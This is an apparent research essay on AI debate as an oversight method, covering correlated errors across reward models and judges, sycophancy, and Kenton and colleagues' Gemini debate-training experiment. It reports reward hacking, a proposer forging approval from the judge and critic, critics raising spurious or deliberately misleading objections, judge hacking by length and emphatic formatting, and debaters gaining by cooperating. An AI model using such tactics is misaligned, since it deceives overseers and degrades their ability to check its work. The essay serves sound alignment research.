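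This variety helped on a summarisation task. The answer chosen by a single reward model beat the original model's answer 85.3% of the time on average, compared with 87.3% for five reward models with different fine-tuning seeds and 90% for five with different pretraining seeds. A larger reward model trained on the same preference data judged these comparisons, so it may have shared some of the errors. Eisenstein and colleagues detected more reward hacking when the judge was PaLM 2, which had not been trained on that data.

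Even ensembles of reward models with different pretraining rewarded some of the same faults. In training for helpfulness, about half of the model's answers became lists, compared with about 8% in the preference data. In training for summary quality, the summaries doubled in length and copied longer passages from the source. In training for factual accuracy, they became short and left out numbers, presumably because a summary that makes fewer claims is less likely to be wrong. Eisenstein and colleagues suggest that training pushes answers far from the examples the reward models learned from, where the models all misjudge them in the same direction. Sycophancy could become more common in the same way, though it was not among the five faults they examined.

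### Are models from different companies more independent?

Training reward models with different random seeds adds only limited variety. Models from different companies have different training data and designs, so one might expect their mistakes to differ more.

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared models' answers to multiple-choice questions. Among 71 models on the Helm leaderboard, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if they had picked wrong answers at random. Among 349 models on a Hugging Face leaderboard, the rate was 42%, compared with 12.7% for random picks. Some wrong answers are more plausible than others, so even models with nothing in common would probably exceed the random rate.

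Models from the same company shared more errors, but on Helm, accuracy had a larger effect. A pair's rate of agreement there was about 2 points higher if both models came from the same company, and about 13 points higher if both were one standard deviation more accurate than average. As models improve, choosing them from different companies may therefore do less to make their errors independent.

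Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, found the same trend among 130 models, using a measure of similarity that corrects for accuracy. They compared only models from different developers, so the trend can't come from one company training its models on each other's output. It was stronger among models trained to follow instructions, possibly because post-training makes models more alike, but Goel and colleagues describe this part of their analysis as preliminary.

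Goel and colleagues also found that model judges favour models that make similar mistakes to their own. As a judge, Qwen2.5-72B marked 71% of the answers from the small Qwen2.5-7B as correct and 67% of those from Llama-3.1-70B. But on multiple-choice versions of the questions, the Llama model scored 51% and the small Qwen model 41%. Judges still favoured similar models after the researchers controlled for accuracy.

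*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) applied the effective-number formula to nine judges from seven model families. In two of the tasks, MNLI and SNLI, the judges decide whether a statement follows from a text. In AlphaNLI, they choose which of two explanations better fits a story. In RewardBench, they choose the better of two responses, which is the task closest to what a reward model does.

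| Task | Effective votes of the nine judges | Accuracy of the majority vote | Accuracy of the best judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI | 2.18 | 72.0% | 71.8% |
| SNLI | 2.35 | 77.7% | 84.2% |
| AlphaNLI | 2.48 | 88.7% | 91.2% |
| RewardBench | 1.99 | 92.7% | 95.5% |

A majority vote of nine judges did no better than one good model, though a developer would need the correct answers to pick the best judge. On MNLI, the average correlation between two judges' errors was 0.391, which limits any number of similar judges to the equivalent of about 2.6 independent votes. When all nine judges agreed, they were wrong 9.1% of the time, whereas the rate would be about 0.02% if their errors were independent.

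Using judges from different families barely helped. Two judges from the same family had only slightly more correlated errors than two from different families, and the most correlated pair, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, came from different families. Keeping only the best judge from each family reduced the effective number of independent judges to 1.93. Asking the judges to reason step by step also reduced it, to 1.94. Weighting the votes by each judge's accuracy gained almost nothing.

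Kohli estimates that ten people would supply between 4.0 and 5.8 effective votes on the first three tasks, about twice as many as the models. But Kohli draws people's answers at random from pooled results and counts the majority answer of 100 people as correct, so a mistake that most people make doesn't count as a human error. The figures are therefore weak evidence of whether people share a preference for being agreed with.

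The average correlation between scorers' errors, even when accurate, does not determine how often all the scorers fail at once. Suppose three scorers are each wrong half the time, and no two of them have correlated errors. If all three are independent, they are all wrong one time in eight. But there could be four equally likely cases: only the first is wrong, only the second, only the third, or all three. Each scorer is still wrong half the time and no two have correlated errors, but all three are wrong one time in four.

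Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, proves this in general and measures the effect with 67 models from 21 providers, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8. Every model was wrong on the same 5.2% of 330 mathematics problems, while the correlations between pairs of models predicted that this would happen on only 2.3%. The measured rate comes from just 17 problems, and its 95% interval runs from 3.0% to 8.1%, so the size of the gap is uncertain.

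If every model gets a problem wrong, a vote can't produce the right answer, and neither can a debate that ends with one of the models' original answers. Chen found that combining models improved accuracy when the models failed on different questions, and that simply adding more models didn't.

### Do reward models share sycophancy in particular?

Most of these correlations concern errors in knowledge and reasoning, which can have causes unrelated to sycophancy. For example, models may all miss a mathematics problem because it is hard. Sycophantic errors could be more or less correlated than these.

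Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026), in *One Bias After Another*, tested five reward models for several biases. Three came from the same training process but used different base models, and the other two came from different developers. All five showed sycophancy, but their length biases differed. An older reward model favoured long answers, while several newer ones penalised length so heavily that they sometimes preferred a short wrong answer to a long correct one. The developers of the newer models had chosen their data to remove the preference for length, and they seem to have overcorrected.

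Fein and colleagues reduced the length bias by finding a direction in the reward model's internal activity that distinguished long answers from short ones, and removing it. This correction did not work for sycophancy, probably because sycophancy involves several features that also help the reward model recognise good answers.

Reward models can all be sycophantic without being sycophantic about the same things. Shapira and colleagues found that reward models favour agreement on 30–40% of prompts, but this doesn't show whether different models do so on the same prompts. Suppose two reward models each favour agreement on 35% of prompts. If those are the same prompts, both fail on 35%, and using two gains nothing. If their failures are independent, both fail on about 12%. If their failures don't overlap, at least one model always favours the correction. Debate needs this overlap to be small,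 which can't be determined from each model's rate alone.

### Which differences could separate sycophantic errors?

Pretraining affects what reward models prefer. In *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026) had reward models score every word in their vocabulary as an answer to questions such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" Those built on Google's Gemma tended to favour words about relationships, such as "love", while those built on Meta's Llama gave relatively higher scores to words about achievement and independence, such as "freedom". The difference appeared even when the reward models were trained in the same way on the same preference data, and Christian and colleagues traced it to the pretrained models.

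They didn't test sycophancy, and one-word answers are very different from a debate about a sales forecast. Different pretraining may also help less here, because it changes how reward models judge cases that the preference data doesn't settle. If the raters favour agreement, reward models with different pretraining can all learn to favour it too. In the experiments by Eisenstein and colleagues, raters slightly preferred longer summaries, and training against any of the reward models made summaries much longer.

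Training reward models on different **data** can give them different errors if the datasets differ in how strongly they favour agreement. Splitting one dataset at random gives each reward model different examples, but the raters' average preference for agreement is the same in both halves. A developer could instead build one of the datasets with many comparisons in which raters prefer a clear correction to a pleasant falsehood. The reversed length bias suggests that targeted data can change a preference substantially, and can also overcorrect it. A reward model trained this way might learn to favour any contradiction of the user, including false ones.

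Choosing different **raters** would help most when people favour an answer because they share the user's mistake. An accountant would be more likely than the author of the business plan to notice the double counting, and a reward model trained on accountants' choices might not repeat the error. But if raters prefer agreement because it seems kind, a new group may do the same. None of these studies trained reward models on groups of people chosen to differ and measured whether the models' sycophantic errors differed too.

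*Mitigating Social Sycophancy via Pluralistic Preference Optimization* (Hatgis-Kessell, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) uses one model to simulate different people's preferences, so it does not test whether different reward models make different mistakes. Given a user's account of a personal conflict, a frozen copy of the model being trained lists other people the advice could affect. The model then writes ten responses, some from those people's points of view. The frozen copy plays the user and three of the affected people, and decides whether each would accept or veto each response. Training favours responses that all four accept over responses that anyone vetoes.

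The method reduced sycophancy considerably. When users said they intended to do something harmful, the rate at which the model endorsed it fell from 34.4% to 3.4%. For general requests for advice, the average gap between the models' and human advisers' endorsement rates fell from 17.8 to 8.0 percentage points. These rates count only responses that clearly endorse or criticise the user. In the main experiment, with Qwen3-8B, the share of responses to harmful plans that took a clear position rose from 16% to 86%, so the 34.4% and 3.4% figures describe quite different sets of responses.

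The trained model also criticised more people whom Reddit users had judged to be in the right. Some of the improvement may therefore come from the model criticising more readily, although it still distinguished between the cases better overall than the alternatives the researchers tried.

This is better evidence for changing the objective than for changing the raters. A model that endorsed users when giving advice could reject that same advice when asked whether someone else would accept it. Two reward models might therefore make different sycophantic errors because they answer different questions, even with the same base model and no new human data.

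Telling a rater to avoid sycophancy may not be enough. *From Constitutions to Control* (2026) used a reward that adds up scores on a written list of criteria, with weights fitted to a Gemma model's preferences. Gemma's instructions included Anthropic's constitution for Claude, which explicitly discourages sycophancy, but the fitted reward still gave sycophancy a positive weight. When the researchers increased the penalty on sycophancy directly, the trained models' ratings of a text depended much less on whether the user had said they liked it. This worked for all three models tested and for kinds of text left out of training.

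For the business plan, one reward model could predict whether the author would like an answer, and another could predict whether a bank would lend money based on it. The second should reward flattery less, because the bank gains nothing from making the author feel good. But if both reward models come from a base model that can't spot the double counting, neither will penalise the forecast for it.

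## What changes when each debater is trained on a different reward model?

Developers can use two reward models in a debate in several ways, and the same two models create quite different incentives in each. With separate preparation, developers train each debater on its own reward model, then have both debate before one judge. With separate scorers, a different reward model rewards each debater during the debate. With a shared panel, several judges evaluate every debate, and their average verdict sets both debaters' rewards.

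### Separate scorers let both debaters win

In the business plan example, suppose debater A defends F, that the forecast is sound, and debater B defends T, that it is unsound. Scorer 1 predicts what the plan's author would like and gives A a 0.9 probability of winning. Scorer 2 predicts what a bank would think and gives A only 0.2. If scorer 1 sets A's reward and scorer 2 sets B's, A receives 0.9 and B receives 1 − 0.2 = 0.8. The total is 1.7. If the scorers give A probabilities *p*₁ and *p*₂, the total is

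*p*₁ + (1 − *p*₂) = 1 + *p*₁ − *p*₂

which can be anything from 0 to 2. To see what the debaters compete over, let *m* be the average of *p*₁ and *p*₂, and let *d* be *p*₁ − *p*₂. Then

A's reward = *m* + *d*/2

B's reward = (1 − *m*) + *d*/2

The debaters compete over *m*, but each also receives *d*/2, a bonus for widening the gap between the scorers' ratings. In the example, this bonus is 0.35 for each debater.

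B can get its 0.8 by explaining the double counting to the bank's scorer, and never has to lower the forecast's score from the scorer that favours it. A can praise the plan and ignore the double counting. The true answer does come up, which is better than a debate where both defend F. But neither debater has a reason to refute F to the scorer that favours it, and the developer ends up with two models that give different answers.

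The debaters can also gain by not attacking each other. Suppose each has an attack that raises its own reward by 0.05 and lowers the other's by 0.30. If both hold back, they earn 0.90 and 0.80. If both attack, they earn 0.65 and 0.55. In a single debate, each still does better by attacking, but both earn more if they learn over many debates to hold back. A constant-sum reward prevents this because one debater can gain only if the other loses.

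*Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* (2026) distinguishes debaters with opposed objectives from debaters that optimise together, which it treats as a single learner. When each debater has a separate reward model, debaters can gain reward by moving from opposition towards cooperation. The usual theory also doesn't cover separate reward models. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025), for example, defines debate as a zero-sum game in which one verifier determines the payoff.

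### Other rules that break the constant sum

A reward rule can look sensible and still discourage a debater from mentioning a flaw. Suppose a debater has an even chance of winning and notices a serious flaw that is hard to explain. Raising it has a 10% chance of confusing the judge, and otherwise increases the debater's chance of winning to 55%. If the debaters split the reward evenly when the judge is confused, raising the flaw earns an average of 0.9 × 0.55 + 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.545, compared with 0.5 for keeping quiet. If the developer instead penalises inconclusive debates by giving both sides nothing, raising the flaw earns only 0.495, so the debater does better to keep quiet.

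The same problem affects the rule of using the lowest score in an ensemble of reward models, which Coste and colleagues found protected against answers that only some of the models overrated. If a developer applies this rule to each debater separately, both lose whenever the scorers disagree. The table compares the rules when one scorer gives A a probability of 0.9 and the other gives A 0.2.

| Rule | A's reward | B's reward | Total | Total in general |
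|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate scorers | 0.90 | 0.80 | 1.70 | 1 + *p*₁ − *p*₂ |
| Shared panel (average) | 0.55 | 0.45 | 1.00 | 1 |
| Lower score for each debater | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.30 | 1 − \|*p*₁ − *p*₂\| |

Under the lower-score rule, both debaters gain by avoiding subjects on which the scorers differ, even though a second scorer should be most useful on those subjects. A developer could instead give A the lower of *p*₁ and *p*₂, and B the remainder. This restores the constant sum but favours B, even when A is right.

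A shared panel of judges makes the two rewards sum to one again without favouring either side. A receives the judges' average probability of siding with A, and B receives one minus that average. Unequal weights also work, as long as both rewards use the same ones. The debaters then defend T whenever the panel's average probability of siding with T is above one half. If one judge sides with T 45% of the time, an equally weighted second judge has to do so more than 55% of the time. Debate with a panel is therefore ordinary debate with an ensemble as the judge, and any error that the judges share remains. *Debate Helps Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) similarly trained several weak models on strong debaters' arguments and combined their predictions, but it used the combined predictions to supervise a strong model rather than to reward the debaters for winning.

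### Is a constant sum enough?

Debaters trained on opposed rewards may still learn compatible goals. For example, debater A might learn to value the judge pressing its button, while debater B might learn to value the score that the computer records. The button and the score agree in ordinary debates, but both debaters could get what they want if the judge pressed A's button and the computer recorded a win for B. One answer is that a single model trained on rewards might tamper with them too, so developers have to solve this problem whether or not they use debate.

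Debaters with exactly opposite goals can also cooperate if they have different beliefs. For example, if each expects an outside audit to favour its own side, both will support replacing the judge with the audit. This is unlikely between copies of the same model, because they mostly believe the same things. Training debaters on different reward models could expose an error they would otherwise share, but it also makes this kind of cooperation more likely because they share fewer beliefs.

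But competition can produce good outcomes even when the competitors' rewards don't add up to a constant. Collina, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent Alignment via Competition*, consider a doctor who consults several AI models. Each model's utility is higher when the patient does well, but also when the doctor chooses its sponsor's drugs. These biases can cancel out when the utilities are averaged, even though no single model has the doctor's goals. The formal condition is that some weighted average of the models' utilities, plus a constant, is within *ε* of the user's utility for every action and state of the world.

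Suppose also that any one of the models could tell the user enough to choose the best action, and that the user knows how each model behaves and responds optimally. Then in every Nash equilibrium, the user does at most 2*ε* worse than with a perfectly aligned model. This is because no model can gain in equilibrium by switching to telling the user everything, so the models' average utility wouldn't rise if one of them switched. That average is almost the same as the user's own utility, so the user would gain almost nothing from the switch either.

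This works because the models' rewards all depend on the same decision. The doctor prescribes one drug, so the sponsors can't all get the prescription they want. If a separate reward model scores each debater, there are two verdicts, and both debaters can win. A developer could use different reward models during the debate by having one judge make a single decision and each reward model score it. The guarantee would still need a judge much closer to a perfect reasoner than the ones in debate experiments.

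The condition on the average also fails when all the models share the same sycophancy. Suppose every model values the author accepting the forecast 0.2 more than the author's real interests justify. Every weighted average of the models then overvalues acceptance by 0.2, and the best choice of constant only reduces *ε* to 0.1. The theorem then guarantees only that the author loses no more than 0.2, however many models take part.

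Collina and colleagues simulated differently biased models by rewording one prompt up to 100 times. The best weighted combination of these simulated models matched the original prompt's ethical judgements much better than any single one did. But each rewording was meant to express the same prompt, so the simulation doesn't test what happens when the models share a bias. In a separate test with real survey answers, combinations of language models also came closer to people's opinions than any individual model.

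### Will a common judge make the debaters alike again?

Training the debaters on different reward models before the debate keeps the debate reward constant-sum, because one judge still scores both, but it changes which answers they start out defending. Suppose one reward model has left A defending F 90% of the time, and another has left B defending F only 10% of the time. They start out defending different answers in 82% of debates, compared with 18% if both had defended F 90% of the time.

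With the earlier judge who leans towards F, the reward for defending F is 0.05 higher. In the idealised model of training, this difference multiplies each debater's odds of defending F by e^(0.05*β*), where a higher *β* means stronger optimisation.

| *β* | A defends F | B defends F | They defend different answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90% | 10% | 82% |
| 10 | 94% | 15% | 80% |
| 50 | 99% | 58% | 43% |
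| 100 | 99.9% | 94% | 6% |

B comes to prefer F once *β* passes about 44, because the judge's bias then outweighs B's earlier training. Training the debaters separately beforehand can delay the shared error, but it gives B no incentive to keep defending T.

Training the debaters on different reward models is more useful when the judge leans towards the truth, because it produces debates between T and F, which two sycophantic debaters rarely have. The judge still makes the debaters alike in the end, but now they both defend T. Assigning the debaters opposite sides would produce the same debates without a second reward model, but one debater might have to defend an answer it believes is false.

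A developer could preserve the difference by training the debaters only lightly, but they would also learn less about arguing well. The developer could instead freeze one of them. In preliminary experiments by Kenton and colleagues (2026), debates with frozen critics did no better than training without a critic, and they concluded that the critic has to train alongside the proposer. They also cite Gould and colleagues (2026), who simulated training by selecting among sampled responses and found that optimising the critic as well as the proposer added little. So it isn't clear how much a developer would lose by freezing the critic.

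### What do mixed teams achieve?

No published experiment seems to have trained debaters for oversight on different reward models. Kenton and colleagues used the same weights for both debaters. *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024) likewise trained a model by having it debate itself before a trained judge. *MADA-RL* (2026) gives answer-writing models and critics different rewards, but calculates both from known correct answers.

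The nearest evidence comes from multi-agent debates. Estornell and Liu (2024), in *Multi-LLM Debate*, explain mathematically how these debates can become echo chambers. In their theory, a model infers the idea behind a question and then answers according to that idea. Other models' responses change how likely each idea seems:

new weight of an idea ∝ original weight × probability of each response given that idea

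Suppose a model starts with odds of 4 to 1 in favour of the correct idea, and each response defending F is twice as likely under a mistaken idea as under the correct one. After two such responses the odds are even, and after five they are 8 to 1 in favour of the mistaken idea. The formula counts every response as independent evidence, even if all five come from copies of one model repeating the same mistake.

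Estornell and Liu prove that as the number of identical models grows, the chance that another round changes their leading idea falls to zero. They also prove that a team's expected accuracy falls as more of its members share a misconception. Replacing one of those members with a model that lacks the misconception should therefore help, while adding another model that has it will not. Estornell and Liu still expect models to share many misconceptions, because their training data overlap.

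One proposal makes three changes to the debate. The first keeps only the responses that differ most from each other, the second keeps those most relevant to the question, and the third has a model list and correct the misconceptions in each response. Ideas can't be measured directly, so the program compares responses by their embeddings, numerical representations of text. Embeddings are a poor guide to whether arithmetic is right. Keeping the most varied responses also has a drawback when the majority is correct, and the proof that it helps assumes that at least half the models share a misconception.

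The experiments used teams of six models and ten rounds of debate. The table gives accuracy in per cent for teams made from GPT-3.5 and Mistral 7B. The first three columns of results are for ordinary debate, and the last is for debate with all three changes.

| Task | Six GPT-3.5 | Six Mistral | Three of each | Three of each, with changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes-or-no questions | 84 | 82 | 83 | 87 |
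| School subjects | 74 | 65 | 69 | 72 |
| Common misconceptions | 63 | 51 | 52 | 56 |
| Arithmetic | 88 | 19 | 56 | 68 |

Mixing the models did not help by itself. Across three mixtures and four tasks, a mixed team never beat the better of the two corresponding uniform teams in ordinary debate. On common misconceptions, where we would most hope that different models would correct each other, the GPT-3.5 and Mistral team was barely better than Mistral alone. The three changes improved most mixed teams and most uniform teams. Because these models differ greatly in ability, we can't tell from these results what would happen if two equally capable debaters differed only in their reward models.

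Wu, Li and Li (2025), in *Can LLM Agents Really Debate?*, found a small benefit from mixing strong models, but mixing could not make up for a lack of them. Their teams of three solved logic puzzles in which each character always tells the truth, always lies, or may do either. The models discussed one character at a time, revised their answers and voted. A team of Gemini 2.5 Flash, GPT-5-nano and GPT-5-mini did slightly but consistently better than three copies of GPT-5-nano, though some of the gain could be due to the ability of the other two models.

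Early disagreement also seemed to help. After Wu and colleagues controlled for initial accuracy and other factors, teams that began without a clear majority identified about 8.5 percentage points more of the characters correctly. This correlation doesn't show that adding disagreement would cause the same improvement.

Once a wrong majority had formed, it was hard to overturn. Gemini 2.5 Flash corrected itself in 34.4% of cases when it started in a wrong majority, GPT-5-mini did so in 30.0%, and the weaker Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite did so in only 3.6% in one of the mixed teams. Models that started in a correct majority ended up correct more than 97% of the time. Corrections of a wrong majority were rare, but they contributed more to final accuracy than any other kind of change in position. A dissenting model helps such a team only if the others respond to its reasons. In a debate between two models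 before a judge, there is no majority, so the judge has to respond to those reasons instead.

### Separate weights and unequal debaters

Debaters trained on different reward models need separate weights, which Kenton and colleagues estimate would double the debaters' memory use. Separate weights could also help, because two roles that share weights may interfere with each other's learning. But sharing lets a model use in one role what it has learned in the other. If B discovers a clear way to explain the double counting, a separately trained A has to discover it independently.

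Different debaters may also compete on unequal terms. *Who Judges Matters* (2026) compared the support that different judges gave the same model, and found that judges gave extra support to models from their own family. Much of this preference seems to come from familiarity. On average, judges assigned tokens in same-family responses about twice the probability they assigned to tokens in responses from other families. Accounting for this difference reduced the estimated family preference by 61%.

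A judge's preference for one debater doesn't necessarily change which answer that debater should defend. If the judge adds 0.05 to A's reward whichever answer A defends, the difference between A's rewards for T and F stays the same. But the preference does matter if the developer compares the two debaters and keeps the one that wins more often.

A large difference in skill between the debaters can weaken the training signal. Suppose A is so persuasive that it wins 95% of debates when it defends T and 94% when it defends F. Detecting the advantage of defending T then takes about five times as many debates as it would if the debaters were equally skilled and A won 55% of debates defending T and 50% defending F.

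A critic can also differ from the proposer by being worse at the task. Elasky and colleagues found that adding a critic improved weak judges' verdicts in three of five pairings of debater and judge, and had no effect in the other two. The critic helped only when it was better than the judge at telling correct answers from incorrect ones, and the judge checked the critic's claims instead of just summarising them. Five pairings are too few to establish a general rule, but the results suggest choosing a second reward model for its accuracy as well as its independence.

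### An experiment that would test the idea

A direct test could start with one base model and two reward models, one trained on ordinary preference data and the other on data in which raters prefer well-explained corrections to pleasant falsehoods. Researchers would then compare a mixed pair of debaters, each trained with a different reward model, with two uniform pairs, one for each reward model. The pair trained only with the correcting reward model is an essential control, because if it does as well as the mixed pair, the benefit comes from a better reward model rather than from the difference between the debaters.

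The two debaters in each uniform pair should come from separate training runs, because repeating a process with the same model already produces some variety. *When Does a Second Model Help?* (2026) found that the findings of reviewers using the same model overlapped by only 52.2%. Adding a group of debaters with assigned sides would show whether a second reward model achieves anything that this cheaper method doesn't.

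The questions would need known answers, which the researchers would use only for measurement. The user should express a false belief in half of the questions and a true one in the other half, so that a debater can't do well by always contradicting the user. Each pair of debaters would train twice, once with a judge known to favour the truth and once with a judge known to favour the user's belief. The researchers would mainly measure how often both debaters defend the same false answer. They would repeat this measurement throughout training, because a single early test could miss the judge's influence.

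If the analysis above is right, the mixed pair should learn to defend true answers sooner than the sycophantic pair when the judge favours the truth. With the sycophantic judge, the mixed pair should start with fewer shared errors and gradually acquire more. Researchers could then repeat the experiment with separate scorers and check whether the scorers' verdicts differ more as the debaters train.

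## Does paying a critic to disagree expose errors?

The simplest way to reward disagreement is to assign one debater to disagree. Under the constant-sum reward described earlier, the proposer receives its share *r* of the judge's votes and the critic receives 1 − *r*. Both rewards depend only on the verdict, so developers can use this rule on questions whose answers they don't know.

In the business plan example, a critic facing the claim that the forecast is sound is rewarded for explaining the double counting. The error therefore comes up even if the proposer and the critic start out equally sycophantic. But exposing the error may not change the proposer's answer. The judge who leans towards F sides with F 55% of the time even after the best possible rebuttal, so training still favours the false answer when the critic points out the mistake in every debate.

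### How a critic changes the proposer's reward

Let *a* be the average share of votes for a correct answer after the critic has spoken, and let *b* be the average share for a wrong one. The proposer's gain from being right is *a* − *b*. If a fraction *q* of the proposer's answers are correct, the judge's accuracy is

*qa* + (1 − *q*)(1 − *b*)

These two quantities can move in opposite directions. The table uses invented figures for a proposer that is right 90% of the time.

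| Critic | Votes for a correct answer (*a*) | Votes for a wrong answer (*b*) | Judge's accuracy | Proposer's gain from being right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No critic | 95% | 60% | 89.5% | 0.35 |
| Confirms correct answers and exposes errors | 95% | 20% | 93.5% | 0.75 |
| Objects to everything, mildly | 80% | 20% | 80.0% | 0.60 |
| Objects to everything, very persuasively | 50% | 5% | 54.5% | 0.45 |
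| Wins every debate | 0% | 0% | 10.0% | 0.00 |

With the very persuasive critic, the judge is far less accurate than it would be alone, but the proposer gains more from answering correctly than it would without a critic. If the critic wins every debate, the proposer gets no reward for either right or wrong answers, so it can't learn from training. An experiment therefore has to measure the proposer's and the judge's accuracy separately.

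### Training Gemini with a critic

In their 2026 experiment at Google DeepMind, Kenton and colleagues trained a Gemini 2.5 Flash-class model on mathematics problems similar to those in the American Invitational Mathematics Examination, a school competition. The same weights served as both proposer and critic. The judge was the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, which stayed frozen. On its own, the judge model solved about 67% of the problems. The model in training started slightly below that level and soon passed it, so for most of the experiment a weaker model was judging a stronger one.

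The proposer and the critic could reason privately before writing, and the judge saw only what they wrote. The judge decided whether the proposer's final answer was correct, and the researchers averaged eight separate votes to get *r*. They knew the correct answers but used them only to measure the results. For comparison, they trained a baseline in which the judge assessed the proposer's solution without a critic, and an approximate ceiling in which the model was rewarded for matching the known answer.

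| Training | Peak accuracy on held-out problems | What happened later in training |
|---|---|---|
| Judge alone | 72.6% | Accuracy fell while the reward kept rising |
| Judge and critic | 74.7% | Accuracy stayed near its peak |
| Known answers | 77.3% | Accuracy levelled off |

Adding the critic closed about 45% of the gap between the baseline and the ceiling. Peak accuracy rose by only about two percentage points, and Kenton and colleagues consider the stability more useful. A developer who can't check answers can't tell when accuracy has peaked, so a method that gets worse with further training is hard to use safely.

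They measured the judge's reliability with the Matthews correlation coefficient, or MCC. It compares the judge's verdicts with the truth:

MCC = (*TP* × *TN* − *FP* × *FN*) / √((*TP* + *FP*)(*TP* + *FN*)(*TN* + *FP*)(*TN* + *FN*))

Here *TP* is the number of correct answers the judge accepts, *FN* the number of correct answers it rejects, *TN* the number of wrong answers it rejects, and *FP* the number of wrong answers it accepts. A perfect judge scores 1, and a judge whose verdicts are unrelated to the truth scores 0.

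Suppose 75 of 100 answers are correct, and the judge accepts 70 of those and 10 of the wrong ones. The judge's MCC is then 0.58. If the proposer learns to sound more convincing, the judge might accept 74 of the correct answers and 22 of the wrong ones. The proposer's average reward rises from 0.80 to 0.96 although it solves no more problems, and the MCC falls to 0.24. Something like this happened in the baseline, where the MCC fell steadily, but with a critic it stayed stable for much longer.

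Kenton and colleagues also replayed debates between proposers and critics from different points in training, because a steady win rate could mean either that neither side was improving or that both were improving at the same pace. Later proposers did better against a fixed critic until about 40% of the way through training, and later critics did better against a fixed proposer until about 25%. After those points, neither seemed to improve much, which fits the levelling off in accuracy.

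The size of the benefit is uncertain because the results combine only three baseline runs and four debate runs, and the ceiling comes from a single run. The share of the gap recovered would be about 37% if the true ceiling were a point higher, or about 57% if it were a point lower. The researchers calculated a 99.87% probability that debate had the higher peak, but they acknowledge that this is overconfident because it treats repeated attempts at the same problem as independent.

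The debate runs also used a quarter of the baseline's learning rate, and only half of each batch trained the proposer's answers. Part of the delay in reward hacking could therefore come from slower training. A baseline trained equally slowly would show how large that part is.

### What the debaters learned to write

Without a critic, the proposer learned to approve its own solutions in comments written as if by the judge or an imaginary critic. About 90% of its solutions included such comments by 30% of the way through training, and almost all did by 60%. It also used authoritative language and unjustified shortcuts, and sometimes declared a problem flawed. Meanwhile, the judge's explanations shrank from about 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial.

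One of these solutions concerned a secretary who types letters from the top of a pile. The boss adds letters 1 to 9 in order during the day, and the secretary has typed letter 8 by lunch. The question is how many typing orders are possible for the afternoon. The proposer answered 128, the number of ways to choose which of the first seven letters remain, because it assumed that letter 9 always comes first after lunch. But the secretary may have typed letter 9 already, or may type some of the others before it arrives. If *k* of the first seven letters remain, there are *k* + 2 possible orders, which gives 704 in total. The proposer filled the rest of its solution with invented approval from the judge and the critic, and the judge accepted the answer.

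With a real critic, the proposer still took shortcuts but did not develop the same impersonation habit. In one debate, it had to find the smallest possible value of a product. It derived a lower limit for a related quantity and assumed the quantity could reach it. The critic pointed out that at this limit, a cubic equation had only one real root, while the problem required three positive roots. The judge checked this and ruled against the proposer.

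The critic also objected to correct answers. In a problem about geometric sequences, it accused the proposer of contradicting itself about sequences that begin with zero. The judge worked through the algebra and rejected the objection. Late in training, the critic often quibbled about a problem's wording, such as whether a number had to be real. This sometimes won it a few of the eight votes but rarely a majority.

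### Can instructions keep the debaters honest?

The usual prompt told the critic to be an "Honest Broker", confirming correct solutions and objecting only to errors that changed the final answer. Early in training the critic often conceded, but by the end it rarely did. A prompt that asked for the strongest evidence against the solution produced the same behaviour.

This happens because of how the critic is rewarded. With the figures in the first table, a critic receives 0.05 for confirming a correct answer and 0.20 for making a mild objection, so it receives 0.15 less each time it obeys the instruction. It receives 0.80 for exposing a real error, but a critic that has found no error still does better to object. If an objection to a correct answer persuades the judge, it is a spurious critique.

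The reward also overrode harmful instructions. In another set of runs, the researchers told the proposer to hide a subtle mistake in its solution and give a wrong final answer. At first it followed these instructions, and in one solution it wrote, "Wait, I was supposed to give a wrong answer". But with training, its accuracy peaked at a similar level to that of a proposer with the normal prompt, whether or not there was a critic. As before, debate reached a higher peak than the judge alone and kept the judge more reliable. The researchers suggest that solving the problem was an easier way to win than defending a wrong answer.

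In a test with a weakened judge, the researchers also told the critic to mislead. The proposer's peak accuracy was still about the same as in ordinary debate, but the judge was less reliable. The critic kept claiming arithmetic errors that didn't exist, and the judge believed it. This behaviour survived training because it increased the critic's reward, while the proposer's harmful behaviour disappeared because it reduced the proposer's reward.

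Kenton and colleagues call this a mild test because a prompt is easier to overcome than behaviour learned in training, so sycophancy from earlier training could be more persistent. If the judge itself prefers the flattering answer, the reward will not discourage sycophancy at all.

### Why critiques needed a word limit

In preliminary runs without a limit, the critic wrote longer and longer critiques and soon won almost every debate, because the judge favoured length. In a blog post about the experiment, Kenton and colleagues report that the proposer's accuracy then collapsed. We would expect this from the last row of the first table, where a correct answer receives no more reward than a wrong one.

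The critic has an advantage because it can read the solution before deciding how to attack it, whereas the proposer has to prepare for any objection. To offset this, the researchers limited critiques to 50, 100 or 150 words and penalised longer ones, but did not limit the critic's private reasoning. All three limits gave similar accuracy, although at 150 words the critic became more aggressive and sometimes dominated.

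Some errors take more than 150 words to explain, so the limit can make a critique of a real error look no better than a bluff. Even within the limit, critics used bold type and capitals and insisted that the solution contained a catastrophic flaw. Kenton and colleagues conclude that with current models, debate training will probably lead to judge hacking unless developers restrict the debaters.

Human judges may have similar weaknesses. In the detective-story experiment by Liu and colleagues, lengthening one side's argument shifted verdicts towards that side by about 11 points, but too few people judged those debates for the result to be statistically significant on its own. The researchers also used only manipulations that had changed at least one model judge's verdict, so an ordinary long argument might have less effect.

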